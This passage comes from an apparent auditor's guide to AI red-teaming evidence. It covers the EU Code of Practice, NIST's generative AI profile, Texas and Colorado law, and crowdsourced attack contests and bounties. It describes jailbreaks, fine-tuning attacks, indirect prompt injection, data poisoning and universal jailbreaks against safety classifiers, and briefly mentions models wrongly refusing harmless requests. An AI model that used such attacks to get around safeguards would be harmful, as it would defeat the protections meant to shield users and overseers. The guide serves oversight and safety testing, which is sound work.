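The first minimum depends on the attacker the provider describes in its risk scenarios under Measure 2.2. If the attacker is a student with a consumer account and a free weekend, a few dozen rephrasings and repeats might be enough. A group with money and a machine learning engineer could, for example, write software that generates and refines thousands of attacks, and the provider's testers would have to match that. Either attacker would keep trying after a prompt failed, so testing each prompt only once would not be enough.

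The Code is much more precise about theft of the model. For outside attackers who are not states, its glossary describes a group roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million. The Code has no comparable description of people who might misuse a model through its ordinary interface. A reviewer should therefore examine the attacker in the provider's scenario before the attack results, because almost any test is sufficient if the assumed attacker is weak enough.

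The second minimum concerns tools and scaffolding. OpenAI explains that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots that answer a question, whereas current models use tools and track information over many steps. Their performance therefore also depends on the setup around the model, which OpenAI calls the "harness". If the contestants typed into a chat window, their prompts are a poor test of a model that customers will mostly run as an agent with access to files and the web.

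Some developers already report more than one attempt per task. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight companies have reported with the requirements of Appendix 3.2. The practices it records include flexible limits on how long the model can work in cyber evaluations, and "pass@5" results in evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Under pass@5, the model passes a task if at least one of five attempts succeeds. Running the contest prompts once is pass@1, the least demanding version.

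### Whether the safeguards hold

Each genuine failure among the other 19,988 prompts means either that the model could not do the harmful thing, or that it could and a safeguard stopped it. The Code requires different evidence for each case. Elicitation deals with the first, preferably on a version of the model with few or no safeguards. Measure 5.1 and Appendix 3.3 deal with the second.

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and gives fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking as examples. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. A fine-tuning attack trains the model further until it no longer refuses. The measure also takes into account how the provider releases the model, which can completely change the tests needed. If the weights are publicly available, anyone with modest skills can attempt a fine-tuning attack,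 which a corpus of prompts does not test for. If customers can reach the model only through the provider's interface, testing with prompts matters far more, although some providers also sell fine-tuning as a service.

Appendix 3.3 requires signatories to test their safeguards more broadly and deeply the more their case for the model's safety depends on them. A provider might argue that its model knows too little chemistry to help anybody make a nerve agent. It has to prove that mainly through elicitation, and its filter hardly matters. If another provider concedes that its model knows the chemistry but argues that the filter will stop misuse, its whole case rests on the filter, which it has to attack thoroughly. A provider that cites a 0.06% attack success rate as its reason for calling the risk acceptable is making the second kind of argument.

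Samwald and colleagues tell signatories to consider how far their safeguards work as planned, how far anyone has got around them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. Replaying known attacks shows whether the safeguards stop those attacks. It shows less about whether someone could get around the safeguards, and almost nothing about how well they will stop future attacks.

The chapter never uses the term "adaptive attack", meaning an attack that the tester revises in response to the particular model and its defences. That omission gives a provider only a weak argument for not running any, because Appendix 3.3 requires "at least state-of-the-art techniques", and one of its examples, a fine-tuning attack, works on the particular model by definition. A provider could argue more strongly that a fixed set of attacks is enough when little depends on the safeguards.

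Weak testing should also make it harder to call a risk acceptable. Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation and for people circumventing the safeguards. A provider that has barely tried to break its own safeguards knows less about both, so it should leave a wider margin.

### People, access and twenty days

Appendix 3.4 requires evaluation teams that combine technical expertise with knowledge of the relevant risk. Its indicative qualifications include a PhD or equivalent experience, having developed a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used, and three years of work in a directly relevant field. These qualifications apply to the team that conducts the evaluation. Contest entrants may be skilled but unvetted, and the provider's own team must still be able to recognise a usable synthesis route when the model produces one.

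The team needs adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes its chains of thought (the reasoning some models write out before they answer), its internal activations, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The team also needs information such as the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation), relevant training data, and earlier results. It could then check whether the training data included the contest prompts.

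Samwald and colleagues give at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. This covers designing or adapting the evaluation, debugging it, running it and analysing the results. Because the figure is an example and not a fixed minimum, a provider may justify a shorter period for a familiar method, and a difficult new method may need longer.

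A computer could replay 20,000 prompts in an afternoon, but analysing the results properly would take far longer. At one minute per response, two people working eight hours a day would need about 21 working days to read them all. Few providers would do this, and they would not have to, because a well-chosen sample would show how often the grader misses a success. But a provider that finished its entire evaluation in two days would have to explain how it had time to look for mistakes.

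The resources must also include enough computing power for repeated runs, and enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that make the model look less capable than it is. Appendix 3.5 normally requires independent external evaluators, and Signatories must give them comparable access, time and resources.

### Where the Code accepts lighter evidence

The Appendix 3 standards apply to the full risk assessment, which a signatory must carry out at least before it places the model on the market, and again when certain later developments undermine the earlier assessment. Between full assessments, Measure 1.2 requires "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated evaluations, which need not follow Appendix 3. The signatory runs them at trigger points it has defined and justified in advance, for instance after a certain amount of training or when more users gain access.

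A contest replay fits well here. It is quick, needs few resources and uses the same inputs each time, so a provider could run it on every new version to see whether old attacks work again. If they do, a broader assessment might be needed. The provider in the hypothetical case is wrong to file the replay as its adversarial testing for the full assessment.

Measure 3.5 also requires signatories to monitor a model once it is on the market. Its examples of suitable methods include bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws), community-driven evaluations, public leaderboards and user feedback. A public attack contest is clearly a similar method. But monitoring supplements the assessment before release, and a signatory cannot postpone that assessment until the public has tested the model.

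The same measure gives outside researchers some protection. Unless a model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, one that already counts as safe, signatories must give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must not train on the evaluators' inputs or outputs without permission, or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. They normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days. These findings have an advantage for auditors because the provider could not easily suppress them or train the model against them.

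The "similarly safe or safer" exemption is in Appendix 2. The provider first needs a safe reference model. This is either a model that was on the market before the Code came out or one that has been through the full assessment with an acceptable result, and the provider must know it well enough to compare the two. The new model then qualifies for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

- The provider foresees no materially different risk scenario.
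- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error.
- No known difference between the models, such as a new architecture or weaker safeguards, could be expected to increase the risk materially.

A typical case might be a smaller, cheaper version of a model that the provider has already assessed. Under the exemption, the provider doesn't need independent external evaluations or have to give outside evaluators free access, but it must still conduct its own evaluation of the model.

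The contest replay is a poor choice for the lightweight benchmark, because the benchmark scores are meant to detect an increase in capabilities and the replay measures how often a model gives in. If the old model gave in to 15 prompts and the new one to 12, the new model could still be far more capable and merely better at refusing. The exemption also has a weakness, because a model that was on sale before July 2025 can serve as a reference without ever having had a full assessment under the Code. The provider must still have no other reasonable grounds to think that the reference model's risks are unacceptable, but this condition is easier to meet if nobody has examined the model closely.

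The network and physical red teaming in Appendix 4.5 falls under the rules on protecting models from theft, and none of the above concerns it. The same appendix lists bug bounties that invite the public to find security flaws in the company's internet-facing software, so both "red teaming" and "bug bounty" are ambiguous in a filing.

### What "state of the art" requires

The phrase "at least state-of-the-art" recurs in the rules on evaluations, elicitation and safeguards. Samwald and colleagues define the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". They define best practice as what providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best methods at a given time. The phrase therefore requires more than what good companies currently do, which is what it might mean in ordinary use.

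Under these definitions, a provider cannot defend its testing by showing that its competitors do the same, so the industry cannot set a low standard by agreeing on it. If every frontier company replayed a fixed corpus once, that might be best practice, but a company doing so would still fall short if researchers had moved on to stronger methods.

Taken literally, the definition of "state of the art" is hard to satisfy, because once all providers adopt the most advanced method, it becomes best practice and no longer counts as state of the art. The recitals relax this a little by allowing a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the systemic risk, and by calling for scrutiny in proportion to the risk. A sensible reading is that a provider must know the current research, use the strongest methods that suit the risk, and give reasons where it does not.

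It is not clear who decides which methods are strongest. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) reviewed 52 studies that recommend evaluation practices, extracted 730 items and found disagreement, which its framework preserves rather than resolves. A key challenge was construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to. There is also little guidance on how much testing is enough. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (2026) warns that without a method for deciding when an evaluation is proportionate, regulators may demand too little or too much.

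In practice, providers make many of these decisions themselves. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, objects that they set some of the criteria for their own compliance, including what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and need not disclose that these were decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. Her criticism is fair about public disclosure, but the AI Office can see more than the public because Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of key decisions and their reasons for relying on a particular method, and to supply these on request.

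METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has released a public-domain template for the safety framework that signatories must write, with headings such as "Qualified model evaluation teams" and "Conducting rigorous evaluations". METR notes that the template does not necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework. Any provider can copy the headings in a few minutes, so polished wording is not enough. A reviewer should ask which stronger tests the provider considered and why it decided against them.

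## Using the NIST framework as a yardstick

Companies that have no duties in Europe, or prefer to cite an American document, often use the AI Risk Management Framework to defend their testing. NIST offers the framework for voluntary use on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. It doesn't inspect or certify companies that use the framework, or penalise those that ignore it. A company therefore has to carry out red teaming under the framework only where a contract, a statute or an auditor has adopted it. The contract or statute is the first thing to read, because it determines which parts of the framework are binding and what happens to a company that falls short.

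Suppose the company with the hiring tool buys its language model from a supplier that promises in the contract to "follow the NIST AI RMF". The supplier could arguably keep that promise without attacking the model once, because NIST lets users decide which of its suggestions apply to them. A buyer that wants red teaming should specify the kinds of attack, the version of the model, the deadline and the records it expects.

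### What the framework covers

The framework has four functions, which EPIC, a US privacy group, summarises in *Framing the Risk Management Framework*. Govern covers policy and organisational culture, Map puts risks and benefits in context, Measure assesses and quantifies the risks, and Manage covers the steps to reduce them. NIST intends Govern to apply throughout the other three.

Each function is divided into numbered subcategories, which describe outcomes and leave the method to the user. In July 2024 NIST added a companion for generative AI, the Generative AI Profile or NIST AI 600-1, which suggests actions for many of these subcategories. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), as the profile is formally titled, includes these outcomes that bear on testing:

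- **Measure 1.1:** The organisation starts with the most significant risks and documents those it will not or cannot measure.
- **Measure 1.3:** Regular assessments involve independent assessors, internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, or both.
- **Measure 2.5:** The system is valid and reliable, and the organisation documents how far its results generalise.
- **Measure 2.6:** The organisation regularly evaluates safety risks and demonstrates that the system is safe, with a remaining risk no higher than its risk tolerance.
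- **Measure 2.7:** The organisation evaluates and documents security and resilience.
- **Measure 2.13:** The organisation evaluates whether its own metrics and testing processes work.

Measure 1.3 is easier to satisfy than it looks, because a colleague from another team counts as an assessor. A company can therefore meet it without giving an outsider access to the model.

Measure 2.6 is the most demanding, but each organisation sets its own risk tolerance. If two companies both used attack success rate as their safety metric, and one tolerated a rate of 0.1% while the other tolerated no successes, the 0.06% from the contest replay would satisfy only the first. Both could be following the framework. An auditor can check whether a company kept to its tolerance, but needs some other basis, such as a law or the customer's needs, to judge that the tolerance was too generous.

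### The thirteen actions that name red teaming or adversarial testing

The profile contains more than 200 suggested actions, thirteen of which mention red teaming or adversarial testing by name. The letters in each action's identifier stand for the function and the first two numbers for the subcategory, so MS-2.7-007 is the seventh action under Measure 2.7.

| Action | What NIST suggests |
|---|---|
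| GV-3.2-002 | Consider adjusting roles over the life of large or complex systems, including roles in red teaming |
| GV-4.1-002 | Set policies for measuring risk in the context of use, with standardised protocols and exercises such as red teaming or independent external evaluations |
| MP-2.3-005 | Carry out plans for regular adversarial testing to find vulnerabilities and possible misuse |
| MP-5.1-005 | Use adversarial role-play, red teaming or chaos testing (deliberately disrupting a system) to find unforeseen failures |
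| MS-1.1-006 | Monitor whether outputs are equitable across groups, with feedback from affected communities or red teaming |
| MS-1.1-008 | Define the uses and harms for which exercises such as red teaming would help most |
| MS-1.3-002 | Run evaluations, red teaming or similar exercises in consultation with people who know the context of use or represent the people in it |
| MS-2.7-007 | Red-team the system's resilience to abuse for attacks on other systems, to prompt injection and to attacks on machine learning |
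| MS-2.8-002 | Document the instructions given to red teamers |
| MS-2.10-001 | Red-team for privacy problems, such as leaks of training data or confidential information |
| MS-2.11-002 | Assess fairness, with methods that include red teaming |
| MS-4.2-001 | Conduct adversarial testing at a regular cadence |
| MG-1.3-002 | Monitor whether risk controls work, for example through red teaming |

Many of these actions list red teaming as one option among several. For example, a company could follow MG-1.3-002 with only field tests and user feedback. Only MP-2.3-005, MS-2.7-007, MS-2.10-001 and MS-4.2-001 suggest attacking the system without listing an alternative.

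Of these, MS-2.7-007 is the most useful to a reviewer because it lists attacks. Besides malicious code and phishing, it includes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. It also includes data poisoning, which corrupts training data, and model extraction, which uses a model's answers to copy it. The 20,000 contest prompts may include some prompt injections, but replaying them could not show whether the training data had been poisoned, and nobody wrote them to copy the model. A provider that cites the replay as evidence for MS-2.7-007 should therefore say which of the listed attacks the prompts covered and how it tested the others.

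MP-2.3-005 and MS-4.2-001 both call for regular testing. NIST sets no interval, but a single replay before release is not regular testing. MS-2.8-002 covers documenting the instructions given to testers. Auditors tend to appreciate this record later because it shows what the testers were trying to achieve and what the rules kept them from trying. In the contest case, the organizer wrote the instructions, so the provider has to get them from the organizer.

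Some of the actions that matter most for interpreting attack results do not mention red teaming. Under GV-1.3-002, an organisation sets minimum thresholds for performance or assurance and reviews them when deciding whether to deploy. Under MS-1.3-003, it checks that the people conducting structured exercises, which include red teaming, are not directly involved in developing the same model. Under MS-4.2-005, it verifies and documents that the results were used in decisions, including the decision to release. A provider could run an excellent red team and still have no evidence for MS-4.2-005 if its release committee never saw the findings.

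In MS-2.5-001, NIST warns against extrapolating a system's performance or capabilities from "narrow, non-systematic, and anecdotal assessments". Even a collection of 20,000 prompts would be narrow if 15,000 of them were versions of the same role-playing trick. In MS-2.13-001, NIST suggests modelling a metric's measurement error and showing that the metric captures the intended concept. For the replay, that would mean estimating how many successes the grader missed and justifying a single try per prompt.

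### Red teams from the public, from experts and from both

In Appendix A of the profile, NIST warns that tests before deployment may be inadequate, unsystematic or a poor match for the setting where people will use the system. It says jailbreaking and prompt engineering tests in particular may not systematically assess validity or reliability. It also warns that results from laboratory conditions and benchmark datasets may not carry over to real use, partly because small changes to a prompt can change a model's answer.

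NIST treats red teaming as one form of structured public feedback, alongside participatory methods such as focus groups, and field testing, which studies how people use a system and the effects of that use. It defines red teaming broadly, as a structured exercise that probes a system for flaws such as inaccurate, harmful or discriminatory outputs. The definition doesn't require testers to adapt their attacks, so replaying a fixed set of attacks can count as red teaming.

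According to NIST, the quality of red-teaming results depends on the red team's background and expertise. NIST describes four kinds of red team, and the choice among them depends on the use case.

A general public team consists of ordinary people who are expected to use the model or deal with its outputs. They bring their own experience, may receive instructions, and can be more effective in large numbers. This approach suits a public chatbot well, because a few specialists are unlikely to think of everything that customers will type. It fits the contest less well, because people who enter attack contests for fun or money are not necessarily the people who will use the model.

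Expert teams know a specific field, such as medicine, biotechnology or cybersecurity. A large public team cannot replace them when only a specialist can tell whether a dangerous answer would work.

If experts are hard to recruit, NIST suggests combining them with the public. Experts could check or modify prompts that the public wrote, which may cover more of the possible attacks than either group would alone. This is the most promising option for the provider with the contest prompts. It could ask chemists and security specialists to pick out the prompts that concern serious risks, correct those that ask for the wrong thing and rewrite those that nearly worked. The provider would need to record who changed which prompts, because a quick review by a specialist would not make this expert red teaming.

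In the fourth kind, people and AI systems attack together. NIST notes that this can cost less than using people alone, and that humans and AI may each be better at eliciting different harms. Models have become much more capable since the profile came out in 2024, so its brief treatment of automated attackers is more outdated than the rest.

Whoever does the testing, NIST says that the results "should be given additional analysis" before an organisation uses them in decisions, policies or risk management, but it does not say what that analysis should include. For the contest replay, a reasonable minimum would be to rate the severity of the 12 successes, group them by cause, check a sample of the 19,988 supposed failures and retest after any fix. Without this analysis, a release committee would not know whether the 12 successes produced only embarrassing jokes or all got around the same broken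 safeguard.

NIST also expects structured public feedback to meet the requirements for human subjects research, including informed consent and compensation. An auditor can ask the organizer whether contestants agreed to the later use of their prompts.

### Where the framework stands in late 2026

NIST is revising version 1.0 of the framework but has not published a successor, so if a company claims to follow "AI RMF 2.0", the auditor should ask to see the document. According to a notice on NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) page, the White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That instruction concerns the framework, but if NIST also applied it to the profile, the actions on red teaming for bias (MS-1.1-006 and MS-2.11-002) would be obvious candidates for rewriting.

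NIST wrote the profile under an executive order from President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, but the July 2024 profile is still the published version. It is now more than two years old, and NIST explicitly left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems, so a company can take every relevant action in the profile and still miss a danger that only became practical in 2026.

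On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence". Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that existing legal definitions stay the same for now. The framework has kept its name, even on NIST's AI topic page, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017). Auditors will see both terms in the same file, and "SI" in a recent NIST document does not imply a more powerful kind of system.

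NIST's newer work is mostly about measurement. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation drafted NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations of language models, and took comments until March 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* concedes that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". NIST's *New Report* presents NIST AI 800-3, which applies statistical models to benchmark results.

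In August 2026 NIST proposed TEVV-Athlon, a four-stage method for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Organisations would use it to build evaluations around their own objectives instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). NIST (2026) also invited comments from people who use evaluation reports, including procurement specialists. The approach suits a reviewer who wants to know why a provider chose its test, but it makes results from different companies harder to compare.

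Two drafts from November 2026 are closer to adversarial testing. One is a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and defences against them, with a focus on agents. It gives testers and auditors common names for attacks, which makes gaps in coverage easier to spot. NIST (2026) is taking comments on it until 18 December. The other, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), concerns evaluations of uplift and is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Because neither draft is final, a company that cites one should give its date.

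NIST has also tried red teaming itself, in a pilot called ARIA that combined it with model testing and field testing (NIST, 2025). The pilot collected both expert annotators' judgements and the human testers' impressions. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that a separate NIST programme withholds its test data from developers so that models cannot train on it. The programme started with models that process images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public safety video, so a provider cannot yet use it to check a chatbot's safeguards.

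Auditors can use this guidance to judge how carefully someone measured something, but it doesn't specify how many attacks a red team should try or what success rate is acceptable.

### How Texas and Colorado give the framework legal force

Texas has written both adversarial testing and the NIST profile into law. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* has applied since 1 January 2026, the effective date in the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*. It does not oblige anyone to test. Instead, it protects a defendant who discovers a violation in one of four ways:

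- feedback from a developer, a deployer or another person who believes that a violation has occurred
- testing, "including adversarial testing or red-team testing"
- following guidelines from state agencies
- an internal review process, if the defendant substantially complies with the most recent version of the NIST profile or another recognised risk management framework

Lawyers disagree about the fourth item. Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature*, a law firm's summary, treats substantial compliance with the profile as a defence by itself. Mondaq's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* treats compliance as a condition on the internal review, so the company must still discover the violation. The second reading fits the text better, because all four items complete the words "discovers a violation of this chapter through". On that reading, following NIST gives a company no defence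 until its review finds a violation, and a company that relies on red teaming doesn't need to follow NIST.

The Act also does not define substantial compliance. This makes compliance hard to judge, because the profile contains more than 200 suggestions, many of which will not apply to a given company. Because the Act refers to the "most recent version", the condition can also change whenever NIST revises the profile. A company that relied on its 2025 assessment would then have to check it against the new text.

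Under the Texas defence, any protection for the contest provider would come from the 12 prompts that succeeded, because the 19,988 that failed revealed no violation. In Europe, the provider wants credit for the failed prompts.

Even so, the protection may rarely matter, because several of the Act's prohibitions depend on intent. For example, nobody may develop or deploy a system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage crime. If one of the 12 responses urged the user to commit fraud, it would show a flaw in the model but would hardly prove that the provider intended it. The Act also protects a defendant if another person uses its system in a prohibited way, so a company is unlikely to be liable under the Act for a stranger's jailbreak.

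The Act also restricts enforcement to the attorney general, apart from certain sanctions by licensing agencies, and bars private lawsuits. The attorney general must give a company 60 days to cure a violation before suing. Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation and from $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one, with up to $40,000 a day if the violation continues. After a consumer complaint, the attorney general can demand the metrics a company uses, the system's known limitations, which would include the 12 successes, and other documents reasonably necessary for the investigation. The Act sets no standard for the quality of testing, so a Texas defence based on red teaming does not show that the red teaming was done well.

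Colorado's AI law of 2024, Senate Bill 24-205, set stricter conditions for a defence. A company had to discover the violation through feedback, adversarial testing or red teaming, or an internal review. It also had to cure the violation and otherwise comply with the NIST framework or a recognised alternative. Colorado's legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026 while they debated changes, so an auditor should confirm which text is in force before crediting a company with this defence.

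Federal bodies can make testing matter without making the NIST framework binding. NIST reports that CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, to support AI evaluation during procurement. OCC (2026), a federal banking regulator's framework for its examiners, has its own sections on testing, auditability and independent challenge. A bank that told its examiners only that it followed NIST would leave most of their questions unanswered.

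### What "we follow the NIST AI RMF" proves

An auditor who finds this sentence in a provider's file, with nothing to support it, can conclude that the provider knows the framework exists and is willing to be associated with it, but not whether anyone attacked the model. The sentence doesn't mention the profile, which contains the thirteen actions, or identify a model, version or date. "Follow" could mean that a risk team works through the subcategories every quarter, or that someone once listed the four functions on a presentation slide.

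The provider may then produce a spreadsheet that matches its internal controls to NIST's actions. Such mappings are easy to find. For example, Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) links the profile to a ready-made catalogue of controls. A mapping shows where evidence should be, but the auditor still has to open the entry for MS-2.7-007 and check whether it leads to a test or only to a policy to run one.

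Who made the judgement also matters. NTIA, a US agency that advises on telecommunications policy, considers self-assessments and independent evaluations both important but different in value, and expects self-assessments to often be a starting point for independent evaluations (*Independent Evaluations*, 2024). Because NIST doesn't certify anyone, "we follow the NIST AI RMF" is a self-assessment unless the provider names an outsider who checked it.

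A claim that an auditor could test would be longer and less impressive. It might read: "In March, five employees who had not worked on the model spent three weeks attacking version 4.1 with its filters on, following MS-2.7-007. They tested prompt injection and malicious code but not data poisoning. The release committee read their findings on 2 April and delayed the launch until two flaws were fixed." The auditor can check each part by asking for a staff list, instructions, logs, minutes or a retest. The auditor can also see that the employees did not test data poisoning and decide whether that matters for this product.

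The short sentence is useful only because an auditor can sometimes prove it wrong. Under Measure 2.6, the provider compares the remaining risk with its risk tolerance. If the provider has never written down a tolerance, it could not have made that comparison, and the auditor can report that it did not follow this part of the framework, no matter how few of the 20,000 prompts succeeded.

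## Inspecting where a crowdsourced attack corpus came from

The provider in the hypothetical case can explain how it replayed the 20,000 prompts, but it did not write them. Only the contest organizer knows who did, what the entrants were trying to achieve and what they earned for succeeding. An auditor needs this history because it largely determines what a failed prompt means. A prompt's failure is informative if it had already succeeded against three other strong models, but not if somebody typed it in ten seconds to see what would happen.

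### The main collections so far

Two early public corpora came from HackAPrompt, a contest, and Tensor Trust, an online game in which players attacked each other's chatbot defences. Like the 2023 DEF CON event, they are now mostly of historical interest because developers have long since replaced the models people attacked.

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan ran a contest with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Participants attacked AI agents, models that can act through tools. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the contest's 44 simulated jobs, each with its own rules. In one, the agent acted as a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and participants had to make it reveal another patient's data.

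Gray Swan's next large contest, in late 2025, dealt only with indirect prompt injections, planted in emails, files and web pages. An attack normally counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it, as Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack its constitutional classifiers, filters that check a model's inputs and outputs against written rules. The rules here concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the first bounty, participants looked for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). A week-long public demo followed, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports the results. *Constitutional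 Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) covers later bounties on four versions of the filters.

| Collection | People | Attempts | Successes | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent contest, spring 2025 | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | Over 62,000 | All 22 models broke their rules repeatedly |
| Injection contest, late 2025 | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across 13 models |
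| First classifier bounty | 183 active | 113 reports | No report answered all ten questions | No universal jailbreak |
| Classifier demo, February 2025 | 339 | Over 300,000 chats | Four people passed all eight questions | One universal jailbreak, after the filters had held for five days |
| Later classifier bounties | Not reported | About 1.7 million queries | 21 high-risk vulnerabilities | The newest filters failed least often per query |

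The success counts from the agent contest and the later bounties are not comparable. In the contest, leaking one patient record counted as a success. In the bounties, an attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" only if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail that an unfiltered model would give.

Newer contests are producing more attacks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds of the injection contest in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week bounty on attacks against production agents as the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge yet, though Beam's developer, Reflection, is one of the sponsors. Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform in October with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). A provider that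 files prompts from one of these rounds should supply that round's figures, because the scenarios and models change each time.

### Recruitment, and the few who do most of the work

The headcount in a filing depends heavily on whether it covers applicants, invitees or active participants. For its first bounty, Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, based on their available time, red-teaming experience and ethical judgement. It estimates that 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the filters at least three times.

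In the later bounties, Cunningham and colleagues counted a user's queries only if the filters refused more than 5% of them, because they suspected that other users were using their access for something besides red teaming. An organizer that makes no such check may end up with ordinary conversations in its corpus, and the provider would then count every harmless question as an attack that its model had resisted.

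Even among genuine attackers, a few people submit most of the attacks. In the injection contest, the 50 busiest of the 464 participants supplied about 88% of the attempts and about the same share of the successes. This is not necessarily a flaw, since they may well have been the most skilled. But the corpus mainly reflects the habits of a few dozen people, and a provider that cites 464 participants as proof of diversity overstates how diverse the attacks are. An auditor can ask for the number of prompts per contributor, under pseudonyms if necessary.

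Some people also enter to learn, and an event can teach them well but still produce weak evidence. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who interviewed 26 people and observed three public events for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, see teaching the public about generative AI as part of what such events do.

### Targets and access

The organizer decides what the crowd attacks. In one injection scenario, participants had to make an email assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user would miss the deadline. That could be expensive for the user, but it is hardly a systemic risk under the AI Act. Anthropic's weapons questions come much closer to one, but the company chose questions whose answers would not be hazardous in themselves, so a reviewer still has to judge whether the results carry over to questions with dangerous answers.

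Small changes in the list of target questions can change the result. In the first bounty, only four reports contained a sufficiently detailed answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 contained one to the easiest. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a malicious person would actually need answered. An auditor should therefore see the full list of questions, with attempts and successes for each.

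Contestants' access to the model matters just as much. In the injection contest, they saw the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew the exact action the agent had to take. Real attackers rarely know this much. But contestants had only a single turn, so they could not build up an attack over several exchanges. The organizers also asked vendors to switch off their additional filters. Contestants who faced no filters had no reason to look for ways around them, so their prompts are a poor test of a product that uses filters.

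The organizers hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant to keep contestants from crowding onto one famous model. Most models had between 130 and 160 different attackers. If contestants can see the names, an auditor should expect coverage to be much less even.

A bounty can also run before launch. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered early access to an unreleased version of the filters. Even then, the public can only test what a company has already built, which Singh and colleagues criticise as an imbalance of power. A contestant can trick the medical clerk into leaking a record but has no say in whether a clinic should give an agent access to every patient's file.

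### What the prizes pay for

People who compete for money do what the rules reward. The $171,800 prize pool in the agent contest rewarded total successes, speed and being the first to break a model in a given scenario. Rewarding total successes encourages contestants to find one trick and reuse it wherever it still works, starting with the weakest models. First-break prizes instead encourage attempts on targets that nobody has beaten. Gray Swan also rewarded people who flagged over-refusals, harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses. If those requests stayed in the corpus, somebody has to separate them from the attacks.

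Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports that teams attacking an email assistant earned bonus points for solving levels that few others had solved, which gave them a reason to try harder levels. The challenge drew 621 registered participants in 224 teams, who made 370,724 submissions and competed for a $10,000 prize pool.

A prize can determine what the attacks look like. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a contest that paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge. Someone who later studied that corpus without knowing about the prize might conclude that successful attacks tend to be short.

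In Anthropic's first bounty, an answer counted towards the payout once it contained half the detail that an unfiltered model would give, so participants had little reason to look for a more complete one. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that better incentives might have produced stronger attacks. For the later bounties, the company raised the maximum reward to $35,000, paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for partial ones, and added a bonus for especially detailed answers. Results from before and after a rule change are hard to compare, so a corpus needs to include the prize rules and the dates they changed.

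### Logs with missing verdicts

In the injection contest, participants could try an attack, read the agent's response and then decide whether to submit it for judging. They submitted 67,634 of the 271,588 attempts. The published success rates count the other 204,000 or so as failures, although nobody judged them. Most of them probably did fail, since few contestants would withhold an attack that could win a prize. Still, these attempts should be labelled "not judged", and a provider that receives the corpus should not assume that somebody checked them and found them harmless.

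Participants in the agent contest could also attack over several turns. If the corpus stores only the last message, a replay omits the earlier messages that set up the attack and tests a weaker one. A usable log therefore includes the whole conversation, the agent's instructions and tools, the model version and the date.

Claims about effort need similar care. Anthropic estimates that people spent 4,720 hours on its first bounty, but the 90% confidence interval runs from 3,242 to 7,417 hours. The company based the estimate on usage logs and calibrated it with participants' own reports, which may overstate the time they spent. In the later bounties, it required participants to document how they had developed their attacks, which is more useful to an auditor than total hours.

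### Who decides that an attack worked

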